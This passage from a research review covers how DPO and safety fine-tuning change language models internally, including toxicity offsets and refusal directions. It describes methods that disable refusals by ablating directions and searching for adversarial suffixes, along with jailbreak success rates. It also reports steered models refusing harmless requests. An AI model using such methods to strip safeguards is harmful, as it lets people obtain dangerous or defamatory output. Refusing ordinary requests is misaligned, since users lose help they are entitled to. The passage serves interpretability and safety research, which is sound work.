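Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested that second claim in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* Lee co-wrote the paper, which partly corrects his own earlier account. They trained GPT-2 medium and three larger models with DPO on the same kind of pairs. Then, in each base model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic units to their average values after DPO and changed nothing else. If DPO works mainly by silencing toxic units, this patch should produce most of the reduction in toxicity.

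| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the reduction from patching 256 toxic units |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

The scores for GPT-2 medium differ from the earlier ones partly because Yang and colleagues used a different classifier. The share is largest in GPT-2 medium, the model on which the original account was based, but is still under a quarter. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion without DPO in *GloSS over Toxicity*. Suppressing toxic value vectors in GPT-2 medium lowered toxicity by less than 0.08, and suppressing more of them sometimes raised it again.

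The rest of the effect is spread across the MLPs. DPO shifted the activations of nearly all units, by an average of 0.66% in Llama and 16.7% in Mistral. What a unit contributes along the probe's direction is its activation multiplied by its value vector's alignment with the probe. The contribution can therefore fall in four ways, depending on whether the alignment and the activation are positive or negative. The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic:

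| Unit | Activation before and after | Contribution to toxicity before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic (alignment +0.5), positive activation | 0.40, then 0.30 | +0.20, then +0.15 |
| Toxic (alignment +0.5), negative activation | −0.10, then −0.12 | −0.05, then −0.06 |
| Anti-toxic (alignment −0.5), positive activation | 0.40, then 0.50 | −0.20, then −0.25 |
| Anti-toxic (alignment −0.5), negative activation | −0.10, then −0.08 | +0.05, then +0.04 |

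The earlier account covered only units like the one in the top row. In Llama, each of the four groups makes up about a quarter of the units whose contribution fell. In GPT-2 medium, 90% of such units have negative activations.

Only 52 to 58% of units shifted in the direction that lowers toxicity, and the rest shifted the opposite way. When Yang and colleagues applied only the opposing shifts to a base model, its toxicity rose, reaching 0.853 in GPT-2 medium. The effect of DPO is therefore what remains after two large sets of shifts mostly cancel out.

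Patching all four groups at once lowered toxicity to 0.139 in GPT-2 medium and 0.138 in Mistral, both lower than with DPO. In Llama and Gemma, toxicity fell to 0.278 and 0.260, slightly higher than with DPO. The model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences also matched the real text a little less well.

This result is less informative than it looks because of how the four groups were defined. They include every unit whose contribution to the toxic direction fell, which is more than half of all MLP units, and leave out every unit that worked against the reduction. Sorting units this way almost guarantees that the toxic ones became less active and the anti-toxic ones more active. Across all units, the shifts had almost no correlation with alignment to the probe (0.001 to 0.004). The patching shows that these many small shifts together cause the reduction, but not that the network contains four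 separate mechanisms.

A second experiment is more convincing because it used no information from the fine-tuned models. Yang and colleagues selected 55% of the units in each group of the base models, according to their alignment with the probe, and changed each unit's activation by 1% in the direction that should lower toxicity. Llama's toxicity fell to 0.241, the same as after DPO, and the other three models scored lower than they did after DPO. One measure of text quality, overlap with real Wikipedia text, fell somewhat more than under DPO.

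The bypass account is therefore right that the toxic units keep their weights, become less active and can still produce abuse if something amplifies them. But DPO does not work mostly by bypassing a few such units. The offset seems to matter mainly because it points away from toxic words itself, and only partly because it makes toxic units in later layers less active.

Even this corrected account depends on treating toxicity as one direction. When Yang and colleagues split it into three directions in GPT-2 medium, roughly for obscenities, milder insults and sexual terms, about 75% of value vectors were toxic along one direction and anti-toxic along another, so most vectors no longer fit into just one of the four groups.

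The same internal opposition seems to occur outside toxicity. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) switched off components one at a time in models with up to 14 billion parameters, on tasks such as summarising posts and writing positive film reviews. On a single input, some components made the preferred answer more likely while others made it less likely. DPO reorganised these effects and could weaken the opposing ones, but did not remove them all.

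### Changes that act mainly on unsafe inputs

The toxicity experiments measured the offset on prompts chosen to elicit abuse, so they can't show whether DPO applies it to every input or mainly to toxic ones. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) compared safe and unsafe inputs directly.

The study used an artificial language in which each input combines a task with something to perform it on, as in the request "design a bomb". Designing a bicycle is harmless, and so is giving the history of bombs, so the model has to consider both parts. A small transformer first learned to carry out all the tasks. Safety training then taught it to answer unsafe combinations with a special null token. The study compared SFT, DPO and unlearning, which here meant training the model towards the safe answer and away from the unsafe one.

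All three methods made small changes to the MLP weights, and these had little effect on safe inputs but a much larger one on unsafe inputs. The changes also wrote mostly in directions that the old weight matrix could not produce. (In the terms of linear algebra, these directions lie in the null space of the matrix's transpose.) A two-dimensional example shows how this separates the inputs:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

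Suppose a safe input is $(1, 0)$ and an unsafe one is $(1, 1)$. The old matrix $W$ maps both to $(1, 0)$, so this output alone doesn't distinguish them. $W + \Delta W$ still maps the safe input to $(1, 0)$ but maps the unsafe one to $(1, 2)$. In the trained models, activations on safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, which were further apart after DPO and unlearning than after SFT.

On its own, the finding about new directions would be weak evidence, because the first matrix in an MLP usually has several times as many outputs as inputs (4,096 and 1,024 in GPT-2 medium), so most of a random change would also fall outside what the old matrix could produce. But Jain and colleagues included a control model fine-tuned to follow instructions as usual, and its changes fell outside to a smaller degree. They also scaled the change, using $W + \alpha\,\Delta W$. Values of $\alpha$ above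 1 made the SFT model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around safety training, while its performance on safe inputs held up.

This change is closer to adding a wrapper than to reweighting, which would turn an existing feature up or down. It relies on the model's existing representation of the task and its object, but it sends later layers a signal that this matrix did not send before. The artificial setting may exaggerate how new that signal is, because the small model had to learn to give a null answer, whereas a large base model has already been trained on many apologies and refusals. Jain and colleagues did find similar clusters when they compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. But the chat versions had gone through all of post-training, so the clusters can't be attributed to safety training alone.

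The model could still carry out unsafe tasks after fine-tuning. Successful jailbreaks produced activations close to those of safe inputs, so the change in the weights barely affected them. The strongest type of jailbreak worked 97.2% of the time against one DPO model.

Other work describes DPO as something much simpler. According to *MetaSteer* (2026), its effect on the hidden state is roughly to add one fixed vector:

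$$h_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x) \approx h_0(x) + \alpha\, d^{\star}.$$

If DPO reduced toxicity only by adding a fixed offset to the model's activations, cancelling that offset should restore the old behaviour. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) ran a rough version of this test in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*. They computed the average difference between the original and detoxified models' activations on toxic text, then removed that direction from the detoxified model's activations. In GPT-2 medium, toxicity after DPO rose from 0.224 to 0.315, compared with 0.513 before any detoxification. In Gemma 2B, it rose only from 0.244 to 0.248, compared with an original 0.486. Removing a direction isn't quite the same as undoing a shift along it, but these figures suggest that a fixed offset explains a fair part of the effect in GPT-2 medium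 and very little in Gemma.

### Can training remove a feature?

DPO's loss does not require a model to lose its ability to represent toxicity. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) measured how well probes could still detect toxicity after DPO. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a newly trained probe scored 0.926 when one probe had supplied the training preferences and 0.992 when ten had. Detection stayed this high even though a model could score well on a probe by hiding what the probe detects. Detection declined more when an ordinary text classifier supplied the preferences, so DPO can make the representation of toxicity less distinct in some cases.

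Some methods try to cut toxicity out of the weights instead. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) introduced a method called ProFS, which finds toxic directions in each layer by comparing toxic and non-toxic text and then projects them out of the weights. As few as 50 examples were enough for a significant reduction. Duan and colleagues argue that most individual layers give unreliable directions, and their own method, GloSS, combines the best ones into a single set for the whole network. It then replaces each MLP's value matrix $W_V$ with

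$$W_V' = (I - P)\,W_V,$$

where $P$ projects onto the toxic directions. These number only 4 out of 1,024 in GPT-2 medium and 45 out of 4,096 in Mistral 7B. In Mistral, toxicity fell from 0.425 to 0.271, while DPO reached only 0.364. Removing random directions had little effect.

The comparison with DPO makes the edit look too good, however, because Duan and colleagues trained with DPO on only 2,000 pairs. Yang and colleagues used more than ten times as many and got a far larger reduction in toxicity in the same model. GloSS also stops only the MLPs from writing along the toxic directions. The attention heads and the token embeddings still can, and the model may still recognise an insult when it reads one, so a low toxicity score after such an edit doesn't show that the concept is gone.

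Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues designed a method, REPO, to directly change how the model represents toxic text. A small classifier attached to the model's last layer learns to tell toxic continuations from harmless ones token by token. The language model trains at the same time to make the classifier fail, which moves the model's activations on toxic text towards those on harmless text. A second loss term keeps its predictions on harmless text close to the original model's.

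They then tested whether toxicity would return after fine-tuning on just ten toxic examples. For comparison, they included two other methods that act on representations: RMU, which pushes activations on toxic text towards random directions, and circuit breakers, which try to cut the pathways behind harmful output. The scores are for *RealToxicityPrompts*:

| Method | GPT-2 medium, before and after the ten examples | Gemma 2B, before and after the ten examples |
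|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.224, then 0.357 | 0.244, then 0.304 |
| REPO | 0.206, then 0.294 | 0.215, then 0.257 |
| RMU | 0.363, then 0.463 | 0.356, then 0.579 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.332, then 0.678 | 0.412, then 0.402 |

REPO did best, but it didn't fully erase toxicity. In GPT-2 medium, ten examples undid 29% of REPO's reduction in toxicity, compared with 46% of DPO's. In Gemma, the figures were 15% and 25%. Acting on representations didn't guarantee durability, since GPT-2 medium with circuit breakers became more toxic than the original model. REPO's advantage was clearest against an attack that searches for adversarial text to add to the prompt, which raised the toxicity of GPT-2 medium to 0.660 after DPO but only to 0.208 after REPO.

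Part of REPO's effect in GPT-2 medium also seems to be an offset, because removing the average difference in activations brought toxicity back up to 0.308. REPO changes the later layers most, and its classifier uses activations from only the last layer, so earlier layers could keep much of their information about toxicity. REPO is therefore better described as suppressing toxic features more deeply, since it has not been shown to remove them.

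There may also be a reason to keep the feature. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, on the same clean text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. As the share of 4chan text rose from 0 to 25%, the base models became more toxic but also better at recognising toxicity. Probes on the attention heads were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained on the most 4chan text than in the one trained on none, and more heads separated toxic from harmless text especially well.

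Li and colleagues then steered 30 attention heads in each model away from toxicity. Under strong steering, models trained on some 4chan text produced less toxic output than the model trained on none, though the benefit reversed when the share of 4chan text grew too large. Their explanation is that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity in directions that overlap with other concepts, so steering against it disturbs those concepts too. They tested this mainly with steering and prompting, so it may not carry over to DPO. But it is some of the most direct evidence that later control depends on what a model learned in pretraining, because they varied the pretraining data and the effect of the same intervention changed.

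## Is refusal a single direction, and does it exist before safety training?

Refusal is a harder case for the reweighting view than avoiding toxic language, which requires a model to do less of something it already did. To refuse a request for bomb-making instructions, a model has to start responding with an apology, which is only one of many ways a base model can continue the request. If post-training builds new mechanisms, refusal is a likely place to find one.

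### One direction that controls refusal

Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The Gemma and Llama developers had used preference tuning to make their models safe, while the Qwen and Yi developers had used other fine-tuning. For each model, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests at every layer and every template token after the request. Using separate requests, they chose the direction that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

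They then gave each model 100 new harmful requests. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. When the researchers removed the direction at every layer and position, the models refused less often and produced harmful answers. For example, Llama 3 8B had declined to write an article accusing a US president of heroin addiction, but wrote one after the change. A separate classifier judged whether the answers were harmful, which matters because a damaged model might stop apologising but write nonsense.

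Conversely, adding the refusal direction at a single layer caused refusals in a test on 100 harmless requests. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't provide them because yoga can be dangerous.

A single direction having this much effect is striking, because Llama 3 8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. But the researchers selected only the most effective candidate, which doesn't rule out other directions that would also work. It is also unclear what the direction represents, since a difference between harmful and harmless requests could reflect the harm in the request, the coming refusal, or both. All 13 models had finished their training, so the experiment can't show when the direction appeared.

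### Other directions work too

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions with gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until removing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it hardly changed the answers to harmless ones. These directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference-in-means direction, or better, and had fewer side effects. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, Qwen 2.5 14B scored 70.8 unmodified, 63.3 with the difference-in-means direction removed, and 67.9 with the new direction removed. The difference-in-means direction therefore seems to carry some information that has little to do with refusal.

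They next searched for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. Given vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at right angles to one another, a cone contains every direction of the form

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

With two vectors, the cone contains $b_1 + b_2$ but not $b_1 - b_2$, because subtracting $b_2$ would discourage refusal while adding $b_1$ encouraged it. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, although some directions in the larger cones worked poorly. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions.

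Removing any one of several directions can stop a refusal. For example, suppose a model refuses when its activations along two directions add up to more than 1.5, and a harmful request produces 1 along each. Removing either direction leaves a total of 1, so the model answers. Adding 2 along either makes it refuse a harmless request. Each direction would pass both of Arditi and colleagues' tests, although neither controls refusal alone.

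Two directions can also be at right angles and still belong to one mechanism, because later layers may compute one from the other. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one of a pair often weakened the other in later layers. They therefore added a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the other equally strong in every layer. Several directions nearly met this condition and still controlled refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together stopped more refusals than removing the difference-in-means direction did. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce this improvement.

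This is good evidence that refusal depends on more than one direction, but the search was biased because the researchers trained every direction to produce the same target answers, which they had generated with the difference-in-means direction. A search over thousands of numbers may also find a vector that controls the model but plays little part in its normal operation. To test this, they searched for text strings that, when appended to a harmful request, would weaken one of the independent directions. The strings did weaken it, which shows that text can influence that direction, and 36% of them got a harmful answer. But the search also rewarded strings for making the model comply, so the 36% can't be attributed to the weakened direction alone.

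### Why one direction does so much

If refusal has several supports, why does removing a single direction so often disable it? Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces part of the answer to the wording of refusals in the training data. Many begin with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry". When a model learns to produce a refusal whose first token is $r$, the gradient of the loss at its last layer is

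$$g = -w_r + \sum_k p_k w_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the vector that the model uses to score token $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability it currently gives that token. Training moves activations roughly against the gradient, towards $w_r$ and away from the tokens the model would otherwise have produced. If every refusal starts with "I", then $w_r$ is the same whether the request concerns poison or fraud, and training moves the activations for both in a similar direction.

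Labunets measured this concentration with the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared stretch factors divided by the largest squared factor. Unlike ordinary rank, it stays close to 1 when a single direction dominates, even alongside thousands of very weak ones. For the first tokens of a set of refusals, the stable rank is one divided by the share of the most common token. It is 1 if all refusals start with the same token and 16 if 16 first tokens are equally common. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open chat model, the differences between harmful requests and the average harmless one had stable ranks of about 1 to 3 over 60 requests.

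Labunets then fine-tuned this model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with one to sixteen different refusal openings. The comparison used the first checkpoint in each run where the model refused at least 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the activations differed along more directions, and removing a single direction prevented fewer refusals. The experiment is small and started from a model that could already refuse, so it doesn't reproduce the original safety training. But it suggests that refusal looks one-dimensional partly because developers wrote so many refusals in the same way, and not because harm is a one-dimensional concept.

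### Refusals on different grounds

Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety, such as when they lack the necessary information, can't do what the user asks, or the request is too vague. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate difference-in-means directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as human. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost at right angles. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to those for vague or impossible requests.

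Yet adding almost any of these directions had the same main effect, which was to make the model refuse more often. The researchers tested equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each. In Gemma, strong steering with any of the directions raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. The wording of the responses varied with the direction. The direction for requests that treat the model as human produced reminders that it isn't human, while the direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

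This is weaker evidence for a common mechanism than it may seem, because once a model refuses nearly everything, differences between directions no longer show up in refusal rates. There was also an exception in Qwen 7B, where the direction for incomplete questions barely changed the refusal rates, leaving them at 50% for harmful requests and 47% for harmless ones.

Ablation gives a clearer sign that the different kinds of refusal share a core. On harmful requests that the models had refused, removing the direction for a single kind of refusal stopped 0 to 14% of refusals in Gemma, 14 to 39% in Llama 3 8B, and 1 to 74% in Qwen. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 81% in Gemma, 70% in Llama, and 87% in Qwen.

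A simple calculation shows why mixing could help. Suppose each direction is an equal blend of a shared part and a part specific to that kind of refusal, and that all these parts are at right angles to one another. Any two of the 11 directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, as in the measurements. If an activation lies entirely along the shared part, removing one direction leaves half of that shared component. Removing the average of all 11 leaves only about 8%, because averaging makes the specific parts much weaker relative to the shared one.

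The results are still not fully consistent. Joad and colleagues also report that removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of 30 to 50% for the other categories. In the pooled test, the same direction had little effect. Arditi and colleagues chose the best of many candidate directions for each model, and differences in how researchers choose the layer and position may contribute to the inconsistency.

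Joad and colleagues used SAEs to find a small set of features active across many kinds of refusal and a larger set specific to one or a few kinds. Averaging the ten features that best separated refused from answered requests gave a direction that also induced refusals, while random sets of features had a much weaker effect.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled more carefully for topic and wording. They wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts. In one set, one prompt might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, which the model can't know, and another for the number of a real private individual, which it shouldn't reveal. The other two are versions that the model can safely answer. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer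 where they were most alike. Joad and colleagues' lower figures therefore probably reflect differences in subject matter as well as in the kind of refusal.

A probe trained to separate the safety refusals from their controls also classified 80 to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly. A probe trained on the knowledge refusals classified only 58 to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, where chance is 50%. The second probe may have learned to detect unfamiliar names, which wouldn't help with dangerous requests. The two kinds of refusal became more distinct in later layers, and Son and colleagues propose that the decision to refuse forms first and the reason for it is specified afterward.

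Both studies measure activations at or just before the start of the answer. The pattern that refusals share at that point could reflect a judgement that the model should decline, or only preparation for similar opening words.

### Recognising harm without refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the user's request with the last token of the whole prompt, which includes template tokens after the request. Attention makes the full request available at both positions, but removing those template tokens made chat models refuse much less often. This suggests that some of the processing behind a refusal happens at the template tokens.

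The test depended on the model's mistakes, where it answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one, because only these cases separate harmfulness from refusal. At the end of the prompt, activations clustered by what the model would do, so the activations for a harmful request it would answer resembled those for a harmless request. At the end of the request, they clustered by whether the request was harmful. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

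Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one. Adding either made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers couldn't distinguish the directions' effects by refusal rates alone. They therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally didn't change it.

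The change to "Certainly" is the stronger evidence, because a direction that only promoted refusals should not make a model answer yes. An unchanged "No" is harder to interpret. It could mean that the model still represents the request as harmless, but a refusal direction might also promote words like "No".

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the steering test. Steering with the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of answers from Qwen 2.5 14B and, in one run, 23% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. It reversed none of Llama's answers in a later run that matched the size of the added vector and compared it with random directions. The effect is therefore less consistent across models than the original work might suggest.

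Some jailbreaks provide further evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate, because they weakened the refusal signal while leaving the representation of harmfulness fairly strong. In Qwen 2, a detector based on the model's own harmfulness clusters caught 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion to get an answer, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. *HARC* (2026) proposes a fine-tuning method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal.

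### Refusals in base models

Most of these experiments examined models already trained as assistants. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base and fine-tuned models. It extended a 2024 experiment that gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. Before any chat training, these models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions.

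The base model may have declined these requests because it was predicting how an assistant would reply, so the figures don't show that it has a policy against helping with crime. The researchers formatted the requests as conversations with an assistant, and declining is a reasonable prediction if assistants in the training text often decline harmful requests. The score also counted stock phrases such as "I cannot" at the start of an answer, so it could include statements of inability as well as objections to the request.

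In Qwen and Gemma, adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base model made it refuse more often. Removing the direction nearly eliminated the refusals that the base model already produced. Both results are what one would expect if chat training had strengthened a mechanism from pretraining.

LLaMA 1 was different. Its base version refused about half of the harmful requests, often bluntly or by claiming not to understand them, while its chat version, Vicuna, refused with long moral explanations. Removing the refusal direction from the base model didn't stop its refusals. Vicuna stopped refusing when its own refusal direction was removed, but not when the base model's was.

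One possible explanation is chatbot text in the pretraining data. LLaMA 1's web text predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came later. A base model trained on conversations with ChatGPT could learn when an assistant refuses and how it phrases the refusal. Developers may also add such material deliberately. The Qwen 2 report describes pretraining data that included instructions and text generated by earlier Qwen models, although this doesn't show what went into Qwen 1.5. Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, which could make harmful answers less likely even without examples of refusals.

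Chatbot text in the training data can't explain every refusal by a base model. Pythia 12B, whose public training data predates ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests when each appeared in a plain exchange between a user and an assistant. It refused all of them after an introduction that described a helpful and polite assistant but didn't mention safety, though many of these refusals were claims of incompetence. People write "Sorry, I can't help with that" in many places online, so ordinary text can teach a model to predict refusals. Chatbot transcripts may explain why newer base models refuse more often and sound more like an assistant when they do.

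A base model's refusal rate therefore depends heavily on the prompt, so 48% is not a general measure of how much refusal comes from pretraining. Labunets found little refusal in the base version of OLMo 2 1B, and removing the model's difference-in-means direction had almost no effect.

### Truthfulness carries over, but refusal mostly doesn't

Du and colleagues also compared how base and fine-tuned models handle facts, which gives a contrast with refusal. They used pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". They patched activations from the true statement into a run on the false one, at one layer and position at a time. If this made the model more likely to answer "TRUE", that location carried relevant information.

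The maps of important locations were almost identical in Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher. The maps were coarse, with weak effects set to zero, so they could hide small differences. Activations from the base model almost always worked when moved into the fine-tuned model, but the reverse often failed. Post-training therefore seems to have kept the old representations of facts and added some that the base model couldn't use.

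The direction for truthfulness transferred even better. A probe trained on the base model's activations classified true and false statements in the fine-tuned models about as accurately as a probe trained on those models' own activations. The accuracies differed by at most four percentage points across six sets of statements. Adding the base model's direction also changed the fine-tuned models' answers as effectively as adding their own.

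Du and colleagues then tried the same with refusal. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with Meta's Instruct version and with Tulu 3 SFT, which other researchers had made from the same base model by supervised fine-tuning. The table gives refusal rates on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| Model | Direction | Harmful requests refused, direction removed | Harmless requests refused, direction added |
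|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none (unmodified) | 21% | 1% |
| Base | base | 17% | 59% |
| SFT | none (unmodified) | 99% | 1% |
| SFT | SFT | 79% | 100% |
| SFT | base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | none (unmodified) | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | SFT | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | base | 95% | 8% |

The last row contains the main result. Removing the Instruct model's own direction almost eliminated its refusals, while removing the base model's direction hardly changed them. The two directions also had a very low cosine similarity. Du and colleagues found similarly limited transfer from base to fine-tuned versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, and concluded that post-training changes the refusal direction.

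Removing the base direction had little effect even in the base model, where refusals fell only from 21% to 17%. The direction may never have captured what caused the base model's refusals, so the failure of the same removal in the Instruct model is weak evidence that post-training replaced a working mechanism. Adding the direction, however, made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests, so something the base model already represented could trigger refusals after SFT. The Instruct model refused only 8%, perhaps partly because the added vector was too short. The researchers added each direction at its original length and did not check whether a longer vector would work.

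The SFT model's results also suggest that a single direction is not the whole mechanism of refusal. The model refused 99% of harmful requests, and still refused 79% after the researchers removed the direction they had selected as most effective. Labunets saw a similar pattern in OLMo 2 1B. The SFT checkpoint refused nearly everything, but removing its refusal direction prevented far fewer refusals than doing the same in the checkpoints after preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Later training may concentrate refusal along one direction, though the checkpoints also differ in their training data.

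Different groups trained Tulu 3 SFT and Meta's Instruct model separately from the same base, so Tulu 3 SFT is not an earlier stage of the Instruct model. Yet removing the SFT direction cut the Instruct model's refusals from 98% to 36%. The two training processes must have used something in common, which could have been structure in the shared base model or similar refusals in their training data.

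### A new link or a stronger one?

Many of these results would make sense if pretraining taught a model to recognise harm and post-training connected that recognition to refusal. The harmfulness representation could stay much the same while the refusal direction changed. This would also explain why base Llama 3.1 refused 21% of harmful requests but only 1% of harmless ones, and why its refusal direction could trigger refusals in the SFT model. A direct test would compare the harmfulness direction in a base model and its fine-tuned version, but Zhao and colleagues concentrated on fine-tuned models.

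Reblitz-Richardson comes closest to tracking the change, using checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. In the base model, the direction separating harmful from harmless requests had a cosine similarity of 0.155 to the final refusal direction. Random directions with a similar spread rarely exceed 0.070, but 0.155 is still far from a match. Directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly, so the estimates were reliable. Over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, the base model's direction stabilized without moving closer to the final refusal direction.

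Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training built the refusal mechanism almost from scratch. However, the measurements came from template tokens just before the answer, which probably have no special role in a base model. We would also expect low similarity there if the base model already recognised harm and post-training only taught it to bring that information to those tokens.

This also suggests a way to reconcile the two sets of transfer experiments. In the 2024 experiment, chat directions worked in some base models, while Du and colleagues found that base directions mostly fail in fine-tuned ones. Suppose a base model refuses when its activation along one axis reaches 1. After fine-tuning, it still does, but it also refuses when its activation along a second axis reaches 1. Harmful requests now produce the activation (1, 6), while harmless ones produce (0, 0). The base direction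 is (1, 0) and the fine-tuned one is (1, 6), so their cosine similarity is only 0.16.

Adding the fine-tuned direction, (1, 6), to the base model raises the first coordinate by 1 and makes the model refuse. Removing that direction from the fine-tuned model takes (1, 6) to (0, 0), and the model stops refusing. But removing the base direction from the fine-tuned model leaves (0, 6), and the model still refuses through the new route. The numbers are invented and real refusals need not work this way, but the example shows that even if fine-tuning kept the old mechanism, the fine-tuned direction can work in the base model while the base direction fails in the fine-tuned model.

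How much fine-tuning strengthens an existing link to refusal, and how much it builds a new one, also seems to differ between models. In Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, the shared direction and the high refusal rates before chat training suggest strengthening, possibly of something the models learned from other assistants. The evidence from LLaMA 1 and the two OLMo models fits better with a largely new link. Llama 3.1 falls in between, since the direction from its base model can trigger refusals after SFT but doesn't account for the refusals the fine-tuned models normally produce.

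Refusal can also depend on moral content other than harmfulness. Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of the activations between matched requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help handling it honestly. In OLMo 3, copying only the harm direction reproduced about 33% of the full effect on the refusal signal, and copying up to 16 directions associated with moral content reproduced no more. In Llama 3.1, the harm direction reproduced 59% and the broader set 85%. The exact gap between the models is uncertain because the OLMo experiment used only 42 pairs and the two models had to be measured at different stages of processing.

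Removing refusal also had different side effects in the two models. In OLMo 3, it reduced the refusal rate from 25% to zero and left the accuracy of moral judgements almost unchanged, at about 75%. In Llama 3.1, that accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions did not lower it. A model's ability to judge that something is wrong can therefore be nearly independent of its refusals or partly linked to them, depending on its training.

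## Does fine-tuning change what a model represents or how it uses it?

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Similarly, in any judgement, the relevant information may be present without affecting the answer, or it may push the answer the wrong way. The readout is how a model turns represented information into an answer. If fine-tuning mainly changes the readout, a base model and its tuned version should share most of their features but use them differently.

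### One set of features for two models

To compare two models' features, researchers need a shared set of features that describes both. The simplest way to get one is to train an SAE on the base model and run the tuned model's activations through it. If the base model's features can reconstruct the tuned model's activations, the tuned model probably doesn't rely on many new directions. Researchers can also track each feature through training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proposes recording a feature's average activation and the share of examples on which it is active, which correspond to how strongly and when the model uses it.

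Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on a base model also work on its chat version in the middle layers of Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. When they replaced a chat model's activations with the base SAE's reconstruction, the model predicted text about as well as it did with an SAE trained on the chat model itself. Transfer failed for the first version of Gemma 2B. It also failed on unusually large activations, which are less than 1% of the total but cause errors that spread.

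Kissane and colleagues took this as a sign that the two models' activations are very similar. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, argue that similarity can't be the whole explanation. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and measured how much of the variation in activations the SAEs failed to explain. Switching the base model's input from ordinary web text to chat text raised the unexplained variation by about 5%, and then switching to the chat model added only another 2 to 3%.

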